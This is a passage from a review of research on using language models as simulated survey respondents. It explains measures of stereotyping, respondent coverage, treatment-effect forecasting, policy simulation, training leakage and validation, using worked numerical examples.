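The kind of correlation matters too, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) explains. A correlation across people measures whether those who gave high answers to a question have twins that also gave high answers. A correlation across questions compares one person's pattern of answers with their twin's. The second can be high even if the twin captures nothing specific to that person, because nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others.

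The same study also relates each twin's error to the person's real answer. If every twin answers 5, the answer is 3 too high for a person who answered 2 and 3 too low for a person who answered 8. The error falls by one point for each point the real answer rises, a slope of −1. A slope of 0 means the errors do not rise or fall with the real answer.

### Differences between groups

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly membership of a group, such as a political camp, predicts answers. They used a standard statistic, η² (eta squared), and compared its value in the simulation with its value among people:

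η² = variation between groups / total variation

stereotyping index = η² in the simulation − η² among people

Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives trust banks, and the two groups are equally large. The variation between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so politics explains 1% of the variation in answers. If 90% of simulated liberals and 10% of simulated conservatives trust banks, politics explains 0.4² / 0.25 = 64%, and the stereotyping index is 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63.

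Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real people and 60% to 69% in the simulations. These are extreme cases. The median index was positive for every model in both surveys, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 if one leaves out a case in which 85% of the replies were unusable.

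To find out what this would cost in practice, Chen and colleagues imagined a marketing or campaign team that uses the simulation to pick the group with the strongest opinion. They compared the team's choice with the one it would have made from human data. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- the gap between the highest and lowest group was typically 2.3 times too large on US attitudes and 2.5 times too large on world values;
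- the team would pick the wrong group in 50% of US cases and 72% of world values cases;
- in 28% of world values cases, the simulation showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less. For two other models the rate reached 41%.

In one case, simulated groups with different levels of education differed by 74 points on whether the government should take responsibility for providing for everyone, while the real groups differed by less than 5.

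The rate of wrong choices is harder to interpret than the other two measures. A random pick among seven political categories would be wrong 86% of the time, so a rate of 50% can be better than guessing. The rate also counts small and large mistakes equally. Among real Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged from 13% to 24% across the political categories, so even the worst choice would be only 11 points below the best. The invented gaps are more serious, because a team might build a campaign around a division that doesn't exist.

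### Why simulated groups can look both flattened and exaggerated

Chen and colleagues' result can be consistent with the common complaint that language models make members of a group too alike. The two seem to conflict, but a population varies within groups as well as between them.

A high stereotyping index may partly reflect lost variety within groups. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each group. The variance is 1 between groups and 4 within them, so η², the share of total variance explained by group membership, is 1/5 = 0.2. If a simulation gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of only 0.5 inside each group, the variance within groups falls to 0.25 and η² rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though the gap between the groups has not changed.

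If every simulated respondent gives the most common answer in their group, the averages can also shift up or down.

| Real support in group A | Real support in group B | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

The same tendency exaggerates the first difference and erases the second. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet's median index on US attitudes was no lower when it gave probabilities (0.104) than when it gave single answers (0.081).

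Stereotypes in the training text are probably another cause, and a study of musical taste is consistent with this. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 Americans from a 2012 survey and say which of 17 genres they liked. Among real people with otherwise similar characteristics, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, but in the simulations the gap was about 56 points. Real women were also 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, contrary to the stereotype, and the simulations reduced this gap to less than 1 point.

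The simulated averages were also inaccurate, unlike those for political attitudes. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres, while simulated ones liked 40% to 46%. Only 26% of real respondents liked gospel, compared with at least 76% in every model's sample. These models are about a year older than GPT-5.4, but age alone seems unlikely to explain errors this large and this similar across three developers. Simulations may match US political attitudes well partly because people write about them so often.

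Richer prompts reduce these distortions but do not eliminate them. Compared with demographic personas, Park and colleagues' prompts combining interviews and surveys reduced the loss of variance by 57% and the excess link between attitudes and ideology by 60%.

### The combination of answers within one respondent

A silicon sample can match the real distribution of answers to every question and still contain respondents whose combinations of answers don't occur among real people. In the invented example below, four real and four simulated respondents answer six yes-no questions.

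| Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|
| YYYYYN | YYNNYY |
| YYYYNY | NNYYNN |
| NNNNNY | YNYNYY |
| NNNNYN | NYNYNN |

In both groups, two out of four respondents say yes to every question, so the distributions match exactly on each question. But each real person gives the same answer to all of the first four questions, perhaps because all four concern the same party's program, and the simulated respondents do not.

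Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that detects this. For each real respondent, they find the most similar simulated one and calculate the distance between them, which here is the share of questions they answer differently. They divide this by the distance to the most similar other real person:

respondent coverage gap = distance to nearest simulated respondent / distance to nearest other real respondent

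In the example, every real respondent differs from the nearest simulated one on three of the six questions, and from the nearest other real person on two. The gap is the ratio of these distances, 0.50 / 0.33 = 1.5. A value of 1 means the silicon sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. With many respondents, Kumagae and Kaneko use the 95th percentile of each set of distances, so the measure focuses on the people the simulation covers worst.

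The researchers applied the method to 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES. They used six models: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained up to eight demographic facts and up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. For comparison, they built two simple statistical models from human answers. The first draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

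| | World Values Survey, US | ANES 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, with each question's distribution corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which ignore relationships between answers. Correcting the distribution of answers to each question to match the human one made the models better than independent draws, but not better than the copula. The remaining gap must therefore come from how answers to different questions relate to each other.

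Both baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. When they refitted the baselines to other people with the same demographics, the independent draws got worse by less than 0.01, and the copula reached 1.09 and 1.11. The language models still did worse than the baselines, except for Llama, which matched the independent draws on the ANES. The comparison shows how much structure the simulations miss, but the baselines can't replace them, because fitting the baselines requires human answers to the same survey questions, and a researcher who has those has little need for a silicon sample.

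Some of the models' simulated respondents clustered around typical people, leaving unusual people unrepresented. Others, especially on the ANES, gave combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. Adding more simulated respondents would be an inefficient fix. Even with 10,000 for every 100 real respondents, the gap stayed above 1 for the three models tested at that size, while independent draws reached 1.00 on the World Values Survey.

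Comparisons of question pairs find similar errors. Ma and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of genres went together. The average strength was 0.25 among simulated listeners and 0.26 among real ones, but different pairs went together in each group, and the correlation between the two sets of figures was only 0.06. In Singapore, the corresponding correlation was 0.28 to 0.42 for attitudes to immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for moral questions.

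Some measures that appear to capture the connections between a person's answers do not. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group does not change the correlation score in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, because the score uses only group averages. On the World Values Survey, answers drawn independently for each question scored 0.994, against 0.995 for real people's answers.

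### Do stronger models match people better?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it suggests that the choice of model matters less than the information in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues found more stereotyping in Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When both models gave probabilities, the median index was 0.104 for Sonnet and 0.059 for Haiku on US attitudes, and 0.103 and 0.056 on world values. Kumagae and Kaneko repeated part of their test with GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coverage improved in three of four comparisons, and both models slightly beat the independent draws on the ANES. But their simulated respondents clustered more tightly around typical people than the cheaper models' did, and neither model came close to matching the copula.

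Giving a model more of the respondent's own answers helped more consistently. Coverage improved for all six original models on both surveys when the prompt contained all of the simulated respondent's previous answers instead of only three.

Park and colleagues' study provides the most direct comparison of the effects of a better model and better information. Given the same interviews and survey answers in the prompt, and no fine-tuning, the open Qwen model matched 69.0% of people's answers and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8%. Giving Opus 5.5 interviews and survey answers instead of demographics raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%, a gain about three times as large as the difference between the two models.

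## Can simulated people predict how real people react to a message, a price or a policy?

Simulated respondents predict fairly well which texts will shift Americans' stated opinions most, but they exaggerate the shifts and often show an effect where people show none. The evidence is weaker for effects that depend on a second factor and for sensitive subjects such as ethnicity. Most of the evidence about what people do, rather than what they say, comes from a different method, in which a language model forecasts a study's result without simulating respondents. There is no direct evidence for policies that no government has tried.

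### An effect is a difference between conditions

The estimand is now a treatment effect, here the extra support that message B wins over message A. If E is again the comparison error, the simulated share of supporters S minus the real share D, the error in the effect is:

E_effect = (S_B − S_A) − (D_B − D_A) = E_B − E_A

Only the change in the error from one condition to the other matters, as an invented example shows.

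| | Support after message A | Support after message B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Simulation X | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Simulation Y | 42% | 42% | 0 points |

A close match on survey answers doesn't establish that a simulation can predict reactions, and a poor match doesn't rule it out. A simulation that overstates support by 20 points both with and without a message still gets the message's effect exactly right, while one that is never more than 2 points off can miss a small effect entirely.

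Effects are also harder to measure in people. With 1,000 people reading each message, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 4.4 points either way. Many messages shift opinion by less than that. Narrowing the interval to about 1 point either way would take 20,000 people per message. Because a single experiment measures effects so imprecisely, researchers compare simulations with large collections of past experiments.

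### Comparisons with published experiments

The best-known comparison, by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and two colleagues, was published in *Nature* in 2026. They used 70 preregistered survey experiments on Americans. GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 treatments, such as reading a text about climate change or vaccines. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports that the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, and that the predictions were as accurate as those of human experts. The accuracy was the same for studies published after GPT-4's training, which is evidence against the model having memorized the results. But Hullman and colleagues point out that the simulated effects were too large.

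In 2025, Cui and colleagues simulated a more varied sample of 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. According to Hullman and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real effects was only about 0.5, and the simulated effects were again too large. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

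Suppose half of the effects that a researcher tests are real. If a simulation finds 81% of the real ones and also flags 83% of the others, then only 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.83) = 49% of its significant results are real, which is no better than the 50% before the simulation. The two percentages are maxima that may belong to different models, so this calculation could underrate any one model. Some of the human null results may also come from experiments too small to detect a real effect.

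Lost variety probably explains part of the problem. The usual test of a difference Δ between two groups of n people divides it by its standard error:

t = Δ / (SD × √(2/n))

A t value above about 2 counts as significant. With 100 people per group and a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations, t is 0.7. In Lam and colleagues' Singapore study, simulated answers had about a quarter of the real standard deviation. With that little variation, a simulation that got the difference in averages exactly right would still produce a false positive, with a t of 2.8, and the effect measured in standard deviations would be four times too large.

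Interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another, seem harder still. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) tested 133 published findings about media and marketing messages. It used more than 19,000 personas based on Claude 3.5, according to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such studies. The simulations reproduced 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions. The 27% figure is rough, because the overall rate of 68% implies that there were only about 22 interactions. The low rate still matters to a campaign that wants to know which message works for which group. Jessica Hullman notes in a post on a statistics blog that most replications with language models have concerned average effects, usually in representative US samples, and that results for particular groups may be more distorted.

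### Choosing among ten messages

To see how exaggerated effects and false positives affect a practical decision, suppose a campaign has ten draft messages. The table shows how many percentage points each would add to support for the campaign's policy.

| Message | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
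| Simulated effect | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.82, close to the result for the 70 experiments. Message A ranks first in both, so a campaign that only wants the best of the ten messages would choose correctly.

However, the simulation forecasts twice the actual gain. If a million people read message A, it predicts 80,000 new supporters, but the campaign wins 40,000. A campaign that needs 60,000 to justify the cost would go ahead on this forecast and lose money.

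The simulation is also a poor guide to which messages work at all. With 10,000 simulated voters per message, the standard error of an effect is about 0.7 points, so every simulated effect of 2 points or more is statistically significant. Four of the five useless messages have significant effects, one of them negative, and F, which is useless, ranks above D and E, which work. A campaign that ran every message with a significant positive effect would run three that do nothing.

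In this example, each additional simulated point corresponds to about 0.4 real points. A campaign that knew this slope could scale down its forecasts, but it can only learn the slope by testing some messages on people.

A high correlation across many experiments may also not hold within one campaign. Suppose each simulated effect equals the real effect plus an independent error. If the real effects have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation is:

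r = s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 5 points and e = 3 points, r is 0.86. Ten drafts of the same advertisement will differ much less in their effects than treatments on many different topics do. If s falls to 1 point and e stays at 3 points, r falls to 0.32. The simulation is as accurate as before, but the messages' effects are now too similar for it to rank them reliably.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are several generations old, and model quality matters. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4. For the combined forecasts of 119 human experts, it was 0.87.

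*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had eleven models take part in nine laboratory experiments from operations management, and counted an experiment as replicated if the result was significant at the 1% level. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replicated three of the nine, and the 72-billion-parameter version replicated seven. Assistant training was a key factor in the successes. Kang argues that such training makes a model unsuitable for simulating people. Both can be true if the training teaches a model the typical reaction but removes the variety around it.

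The strongest recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave several models the plans that economists had publicly registered before running their trials, and asked the models to predict the effect on each outcome, with a range. The models had no internet access, and the results first appeared after each model's training data ended. The screened sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. This method uses no personas, so its success doesn't show that simulated respondents would do as well.

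The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and result, for 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
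| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

All the models did better than both simple rules, and after GPT-5.1 the differences between models were small. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-no outcome that splits people evenly.

The median error makes the forecasts look better than they are, because many real effects are also small and a few papers account for much of the error. Part of each gap between forecast and result is sampling error in the trial. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 0.0145, while the squared effects averaged 0.0383. The square roots give a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations and a typical effect of 0.20. The forecasts are informative, but their typical error is more than half the size of a typical effect.

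The models exaggerated effects only mildly. For the three newest models, real effects rose by 0.86 to 0.90 standard deviations for each standard deviation of forecast effect, compared with 0.4 in the ten-message example. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for every model except GPT-5.1 they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the ranges can help a decision maker see which forecasts to check with a trial.

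The sample is skewed toward questions that are easy to forecast. Vivalt's procedure extracted 14,103 questions from the plans and dropped most of them because no result in the finished paper matched them closely enough. Studies with longer plans also tended to have smaller errors.

### Models trained on human behavior

Fine-tuning a model on people's answers in past experiments can also improve its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies entirely absent from the training data, their best model, which has 14 billion parameters, made predictions that were 36% better aligned with the distributions of answers.

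The developers of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, wrote that it can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language. Hullman and colleagues report that the developers tested it on participants and whole experiments left out of the training. The score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better.

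This score is a poor measure of how well a model predicts treatment effects. Suppose 60% of people choose an option in condition A and 65% in condition B. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities scores 0.660. A model that predicts 62.5% in both conditions scores 0.662, only 0.2% worse, even though it predicts no effect.

Centaur's developers also ran a harder test, in which the model continued from its own earlier choices instead of a real participant's, so mistakes could build up. Even so, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports pointed criticism of the broad claim about Centaur, including disagreement about what the model predicts.

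The kinds of experiment available for training also limit what simulations can predict. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of the studies that Cui and colleagues collected for training and keeps others for testing. It includes only experiments that fit entirely into text and don't involve several rounds of interaction. A good score on such a test supports predictions about how people react to a written scenario, but it is much weaker evidence about how they bargain or how a shopper behaves when walking past a shelf.

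### What people say and what people do

The 70 experiments measured opinions in online surveys. A message that makes 5% more people say they will get vaccinated may raise the number of vaccinations by far less. Even a simulation that reproduced the survey answers perfectly would have the same gap between what people say and what they do. In ASME's terms, the weak point would be the relevance of the quantity of interest.

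Field experiments observe people in their ordinary lives, so they come closer to measuring actual behavior. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. The results were uneven, either strongly skewed or in two clusters, and experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially difficult to predict. The 78% also needs to be compared with a baseline, because published experiments tend to report effects in the expected direction, and a system that always predicted that direction might score well. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data.

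Vivalt's sample also covers behavior. One question is how a set of pricing offers will change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The two studies suggest that current models can forecast behavior with useful accuracy when given a detailed description of the trial. Neither study tested whether a group of simulated shoppers would behave like real ones.

There is less direct evidence on simulated buyers, and it is less encouraging. Among the operations management experiments, models most often failed to replicate the one on how waiting time affects purchases. Miller reports that Nicole Meister and colleagues gave models a group's answers to related questions, which helped the models predict opinions more than preferences. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad probably distrusts other technology as well, but a model can't infer from a reader's liking for war books whether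 they also like mysteries.

Economic theory provides a rough check on simulated reactions to price, since a higher price should normally reduce sales. Hullman and colleagues mention a study in which GPT models' demand fell as prices rose, but not steadily. The researchers saw the irregularities as a chance to learn something new about consumers. Random variation and sensitivity to prompt wording would also produce irregularities, so they are a reason to repeat the simulation before interpreting them. Even a smooth downward curve shows only that the model reproduces the general pattern. A company setting a price needs to know how much demand falls, and it has to check the simulated figure against real purchases.

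### Policies that nobody has tried

A company can usually check a simulated reaction to a message, because testing the message on a few hundred people is cheap. A government cannot try a housing reform on a copy of a city, which is why simulated societies attract policy researchers. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built for such policy questions. At each step, its simulated individuals receive news and local information and choose an action, and their combined actions change the conditions they face at the next step.

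To test a policy, the researcher copies a run up to a chosen step, adds the policy to the copy, and lets both runs continue. If Y is an outcome such as the level of segregation, the effect at step t is:

Δ_t = Y_t (with the policy) − Y_t (without it)

Because the two runs share the same population, decision model and history, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy alone. This holds only inside the simulation, and even there only approximately, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

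Their largest policy case simulates where households live in Chicago, using weighted agents that represent about 2.65 million residents. The researchers started from the pattern in the 2010 census and moved 15% of the households at random. This lowered an index of separation between Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716, where 0 is an even mix and 1 is complete separation. After 15 steps in which households decided whether to move, the index had risen to 0.782, recovering a little over half of the drop.

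This is evidence that the simulated households sort themselves somewhat as real households have. The platform lets a researcher add a new transit line or a housing program, but the census comparison doesn't test how households would react to either. Part of the match comes from limits on moving that the researchers imposed. When they removed those limits, segregation exceeded the census level.

In the other cases, much depends on what the researchers compare with reality. Zhang and colleagues simulated 600 consumers in the German car market and reproduced the monthly shares of 13 brand groups over 41 months with an average error of 0.44 percentage points. But they had used the actual registration figures to adjust the simulated shares, so the match is like that of the spring model tuned to the stent's force. They call the result a calibrated reconstruction and treat forecasting as a separate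 question.

A stricter test had 300 simulated manufacturing firms answer a monthly business survey and used their answers to predict the official index for 32 months after the language model's training data ended. The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 17 out of 29 times (58.6%), and market forecasters did so 15 times (51.7%). This is a small advantage, and predicting next month's index is a different task from predicting the effect of a new policy.

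Zhang and colleagues concede that what-if questions are the platform's most valuable use and the hardest to validate, "because the counterfactual did not happen". They describe the comparison between two runs as a contrast under the model's own assumptions, and say that claims about real causes and effects need outside validation. They are right, so the platform's good record on past data cannot show whether its policy predictions are accurate.

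*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from software that simulates office procedures to show how a simulation can match past records and still mispredict the effect of a change. In a loan office's records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program reproduced the whole recorded history perfectly, but it ignored the recorded durations and always assumed one day. When the researchers tested what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, the program's prediction was a full day late. No comparison with the records could have exposed the mistake, because the duration had never varied.

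The same thing can happen with simulated people. Suppose a city's bus fare has always been $2 and residents make 100,000 trips a day. Two models both reproduce this history perfectly:

Model 1: trips = 100,000

Model 2: trips = 100,000 − 20,000 × (fare − 2)

At a fare of $3, model 1 predicts 100,000 trips and model 2 predicts 80,000. Choosing between them requires a change in the fare, not more years of data at the current fare.

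Some faults can be found without such data. A researcher can change an input and check that the outcome changes in a plausible direction and that results from before the change stay the same. This would reveal the fault in model 1 if the city knows that fares matter at all, but it couldn't show whether the 20,000 in model 2 is right.

To check a predicted effect size, researchers need cases where the policy changed and a comparison group that shows what would have happened otherwise. Randomized trials have control groups for this. For policies that apply to whole regions, researchers can compare places that did and did not adopt them. Vivalt's original 39 papers include two studies of this kind, on school phone bans and on rules against buying sugary drinks with food assistance, which is too few to say how accurate such forecasts are. A city planning to raise its fare to $3 could ask the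 simulation to predict what happened after smaller increases elsewhere, keeping the results out of the prompt. If the largest of those increases was 25 cents, the planned $1 increase would be four times as large as any the simulation had been tested on.

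## Does a good match on known questions carry over to new ones?

A good match on old questions often carries over to similar new ones, but it cannot guarantee an accurate answer to any particular new question. There is little reason, apart from testing, to simulate answers that a survey has already collected, so a silicon sample is nearly always used on questions it was not tested on. Engineers call the problem of whether test results hold for a new use "applicability." When they model a stent, the laws of motion help them extend test results to untested conditions. Researchers who simulate people instead have to design tests that imitate the step from old questions to new ones.

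### Validate, then simulate

Hullman and colleagues describe a common practice they call "validate-then-simulate". A researcher collects people's answers to some questions, shows that a model's answers are similar, and then uses the model alone to answer related questions. Some researchers change only the number of rounds in a game on which they have already checked the model, while others reproduce a few results from trust games and then recommend the model for studying human trust in general.

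Hullman and colleagues argue that this practice cannot guarantee valid conclusions, however good the match. They rely on *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), which gives two conditions for replacing human measurements with a model's output. The first is no training leakage, meaning that the test questions and their results did not influence the model's training. The second is that replacing people's answers with the model's does not change the result being calculated, whether that is an average, a difference between groups or a treatment effect.

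A researcher would need people's answers to a new question to show that replacing human respondents with a language model is harmless for that question, and would then have little reason to simulate the answers. This is a strong argument against publishing a simulated treatment effect as if it had come from an experiment. But it doesn't show that the errors on new questions are large, which only tests can establish.

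### Training leakage

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 old survey questions, and the results of 60 of them were in its training data. The model is off by 3 percentage points on those 60 and by 9 points on the other 40. Its average error in the test is:

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4 points

The training data cannot contain the results of a survey that nobody has run, so researchers should expect an error of about 9 points on a new question.

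Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of the official description of each of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. The model completed 344 word for word. Telling it to ignore everything after the bill's date only reduced the number to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73, so it did not reliably reduce leakage.

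GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether the House would pass a bill 91.2% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed. The exact completions are much better evidence that the model had seen the bills.

A model that cannot recite a text may still have learned from it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked models to recall questionnaire items by number or to supply the item that follows a given one. They almost never could, which rules out word-for-word memory as the explanation for their scores. But the study could not rule out that the models had seen paraphrases or translations. Survey results are even harder to trace, since newspapers report the same percentage in many wordings.

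Researchers can avoid leakage by using a model with published weights and testing it only on material that appeared after the weights were released, or on confidential documents that were never public. Neither approach is easy with the strongest commercial models, whose training data are secret and can change with each update. Test questions sent to a commercial service may also be used to train later models.

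### Small errors in the wrong places

Even without leakage, a model can be nearly right about everyone and still give the wrong answer to the research question. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of how donations depend on political party. In made-up numbers, supporters of party A donate $20 on average and supporters of party B donate $24. The model errs by $1.50 in each case, downward for A and upward for B:

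| | Party A | Party B | Average, if the parties are equal in size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $20.00 | $24.00 | $22.00 | $4.00 |
| Simulation | $18.50 | $25.50 | $22.00 | $7.00 |

The average error is zero, but the estimated party difference is 75% too large. If a regression codes party as Z, with 0 for A and 1 for B, and ε is the model's error, the general result is:

simulated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

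The covariance, which measures how strongly the error rises with Z, is 0.75. Dividing it by the variance of Z, 0.25, gives a bias of $3. If the error fell with Z by the same amount instead, the simulated difference would be only $1.

A cap on the individual errors limits the error in the difference, as Ludwig and colleagues show. If the model is never off by more than $1.50, the difference can't be off by more than $3. But nobody knows the cap for a question that people haven't answered. Errors that depend on group membership are also common, such as the exaggerated differences between groups that Chen and colleagues found. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman adds that such errors arise whenever a model is more accurate for some kinds of people, or for scenarios closer to its training data.

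In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a project in which a model labels documents and a researcher then runs a regression on the labels. The labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

An extreme example shows how accurate labels can mislead. Suppose 30% of the posts by each party's supporters are hostile, and a model mislabels 10% of the posts on each side. If all its errors for party A are harmless posts marked hostile, and all its errors for party B are hostile posts it misses, it will label 40% of party A's posts and 20% of party B's as hostile. The model is 90% accurate, but its labels show a 20-point difference that doesn't exist. With 5,000 posts per party, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 18 to 22 points.

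The same thing happens with real labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) used GPT-4o's labels to estimate five quantities. The intervals based on the model alone contained the true value about 90% of the time for one quantity and between 0% and 70% of the time for the other four. Both studies concern labels on documents, not survey answers. Simulated respondents given only demographics are much less than 90% accurate about individuals, so this kind of bias could be larger for them, though its size depends on how the errors are distributed.

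*Plausible but Not Valid* suggests that researchers without human answers gain little by asking several models and trusting whatever they agree on. The models agreed with one another about as much as the median model agreed with people, with a score of about 0.71 in both cases, probably because they make similar mistakes, which remain when their answers are averaged.

### Questions newer than the model

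The most direct test of transfer uses questions that people answered after the model's training ended. Hullman and colleagues report that a 2025 review of 53 studies by Anthis and colleagues found only one, the comparison with 70 experiments, that had tested a model on new scenarios. Such tests have since become more common.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its analysis in advance and predicted the answers to 22 questions that a survey added in its 2026 wave. Ten of these had appeared two waves earlier, in 2024, and the other 12 were completely new. The 12 new questions were no harder to predict than the ten returning ones, so memory of earlier waves doesn't explain the model's performance.

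The simulated answers were informative for ranking but not for full distributions. The prompted model's distribution differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 22 questions, and the two fine-tuned models' distributions did so on 21 and 22 questions, respectively. Some of the gaps were very large. The prompted model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about one topic, but 56% said they knew nothing. A planner relying on the simulation would have decided that the public didn't need an information campaign.

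*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) describes a broader test that uses 250 questions from 25 polls in nine countries. Nine polling organizations ran the polls in October and early November 2026, after training had ended for every model in the study. The models had no search tools, so they could not look up the published results.

A recent question can still closely resemble older ones. An October poll on a president's approval is much like the September one, and a model can do well by repeating the old figure. If a company wants to simulate reactions to an unfamiliar product, the test questions should be unfamiliar in the same way. These tests also need replacing over time, because the next model's training data may include the results.

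### Scenarios drawn at random from a defined set

Another approach is to list every scenario of interest, draw some at random, and ask people only about those. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this removes the distortion from leakage, because a random sample contains memorized cases in about the same proportion as the full list. The average error in the sample is then a fair estimate of the average error across the list.

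Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used this method for strategic games. They started with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Without further instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of runs, while most students in the original experiment asked for 17 or 18.

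Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions describing how many steps ahead a player thinks, and found the mixture that best reproduced the choices of the 108 students. They then tried the same mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs. For comparison, they repeated both steps with a deliberately silly set of instructions, such as "You always pick 11" and "You always pick 12". The table shows the distance from people's choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

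| Instructions | Original game, used for tuning | Variant with a nearly free bonus | Variant with an extra way to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steps of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Always pick a given number | 0 | worse than no instructions | worse than no instructions |

The silly instructions fit the original game perfectly because a mixture of fixed numbers can copy any distribution. The problem appeared only when the rules changed. Tuning on half of the students and testing on the other half would not have exposed it, since both halves played the same game.

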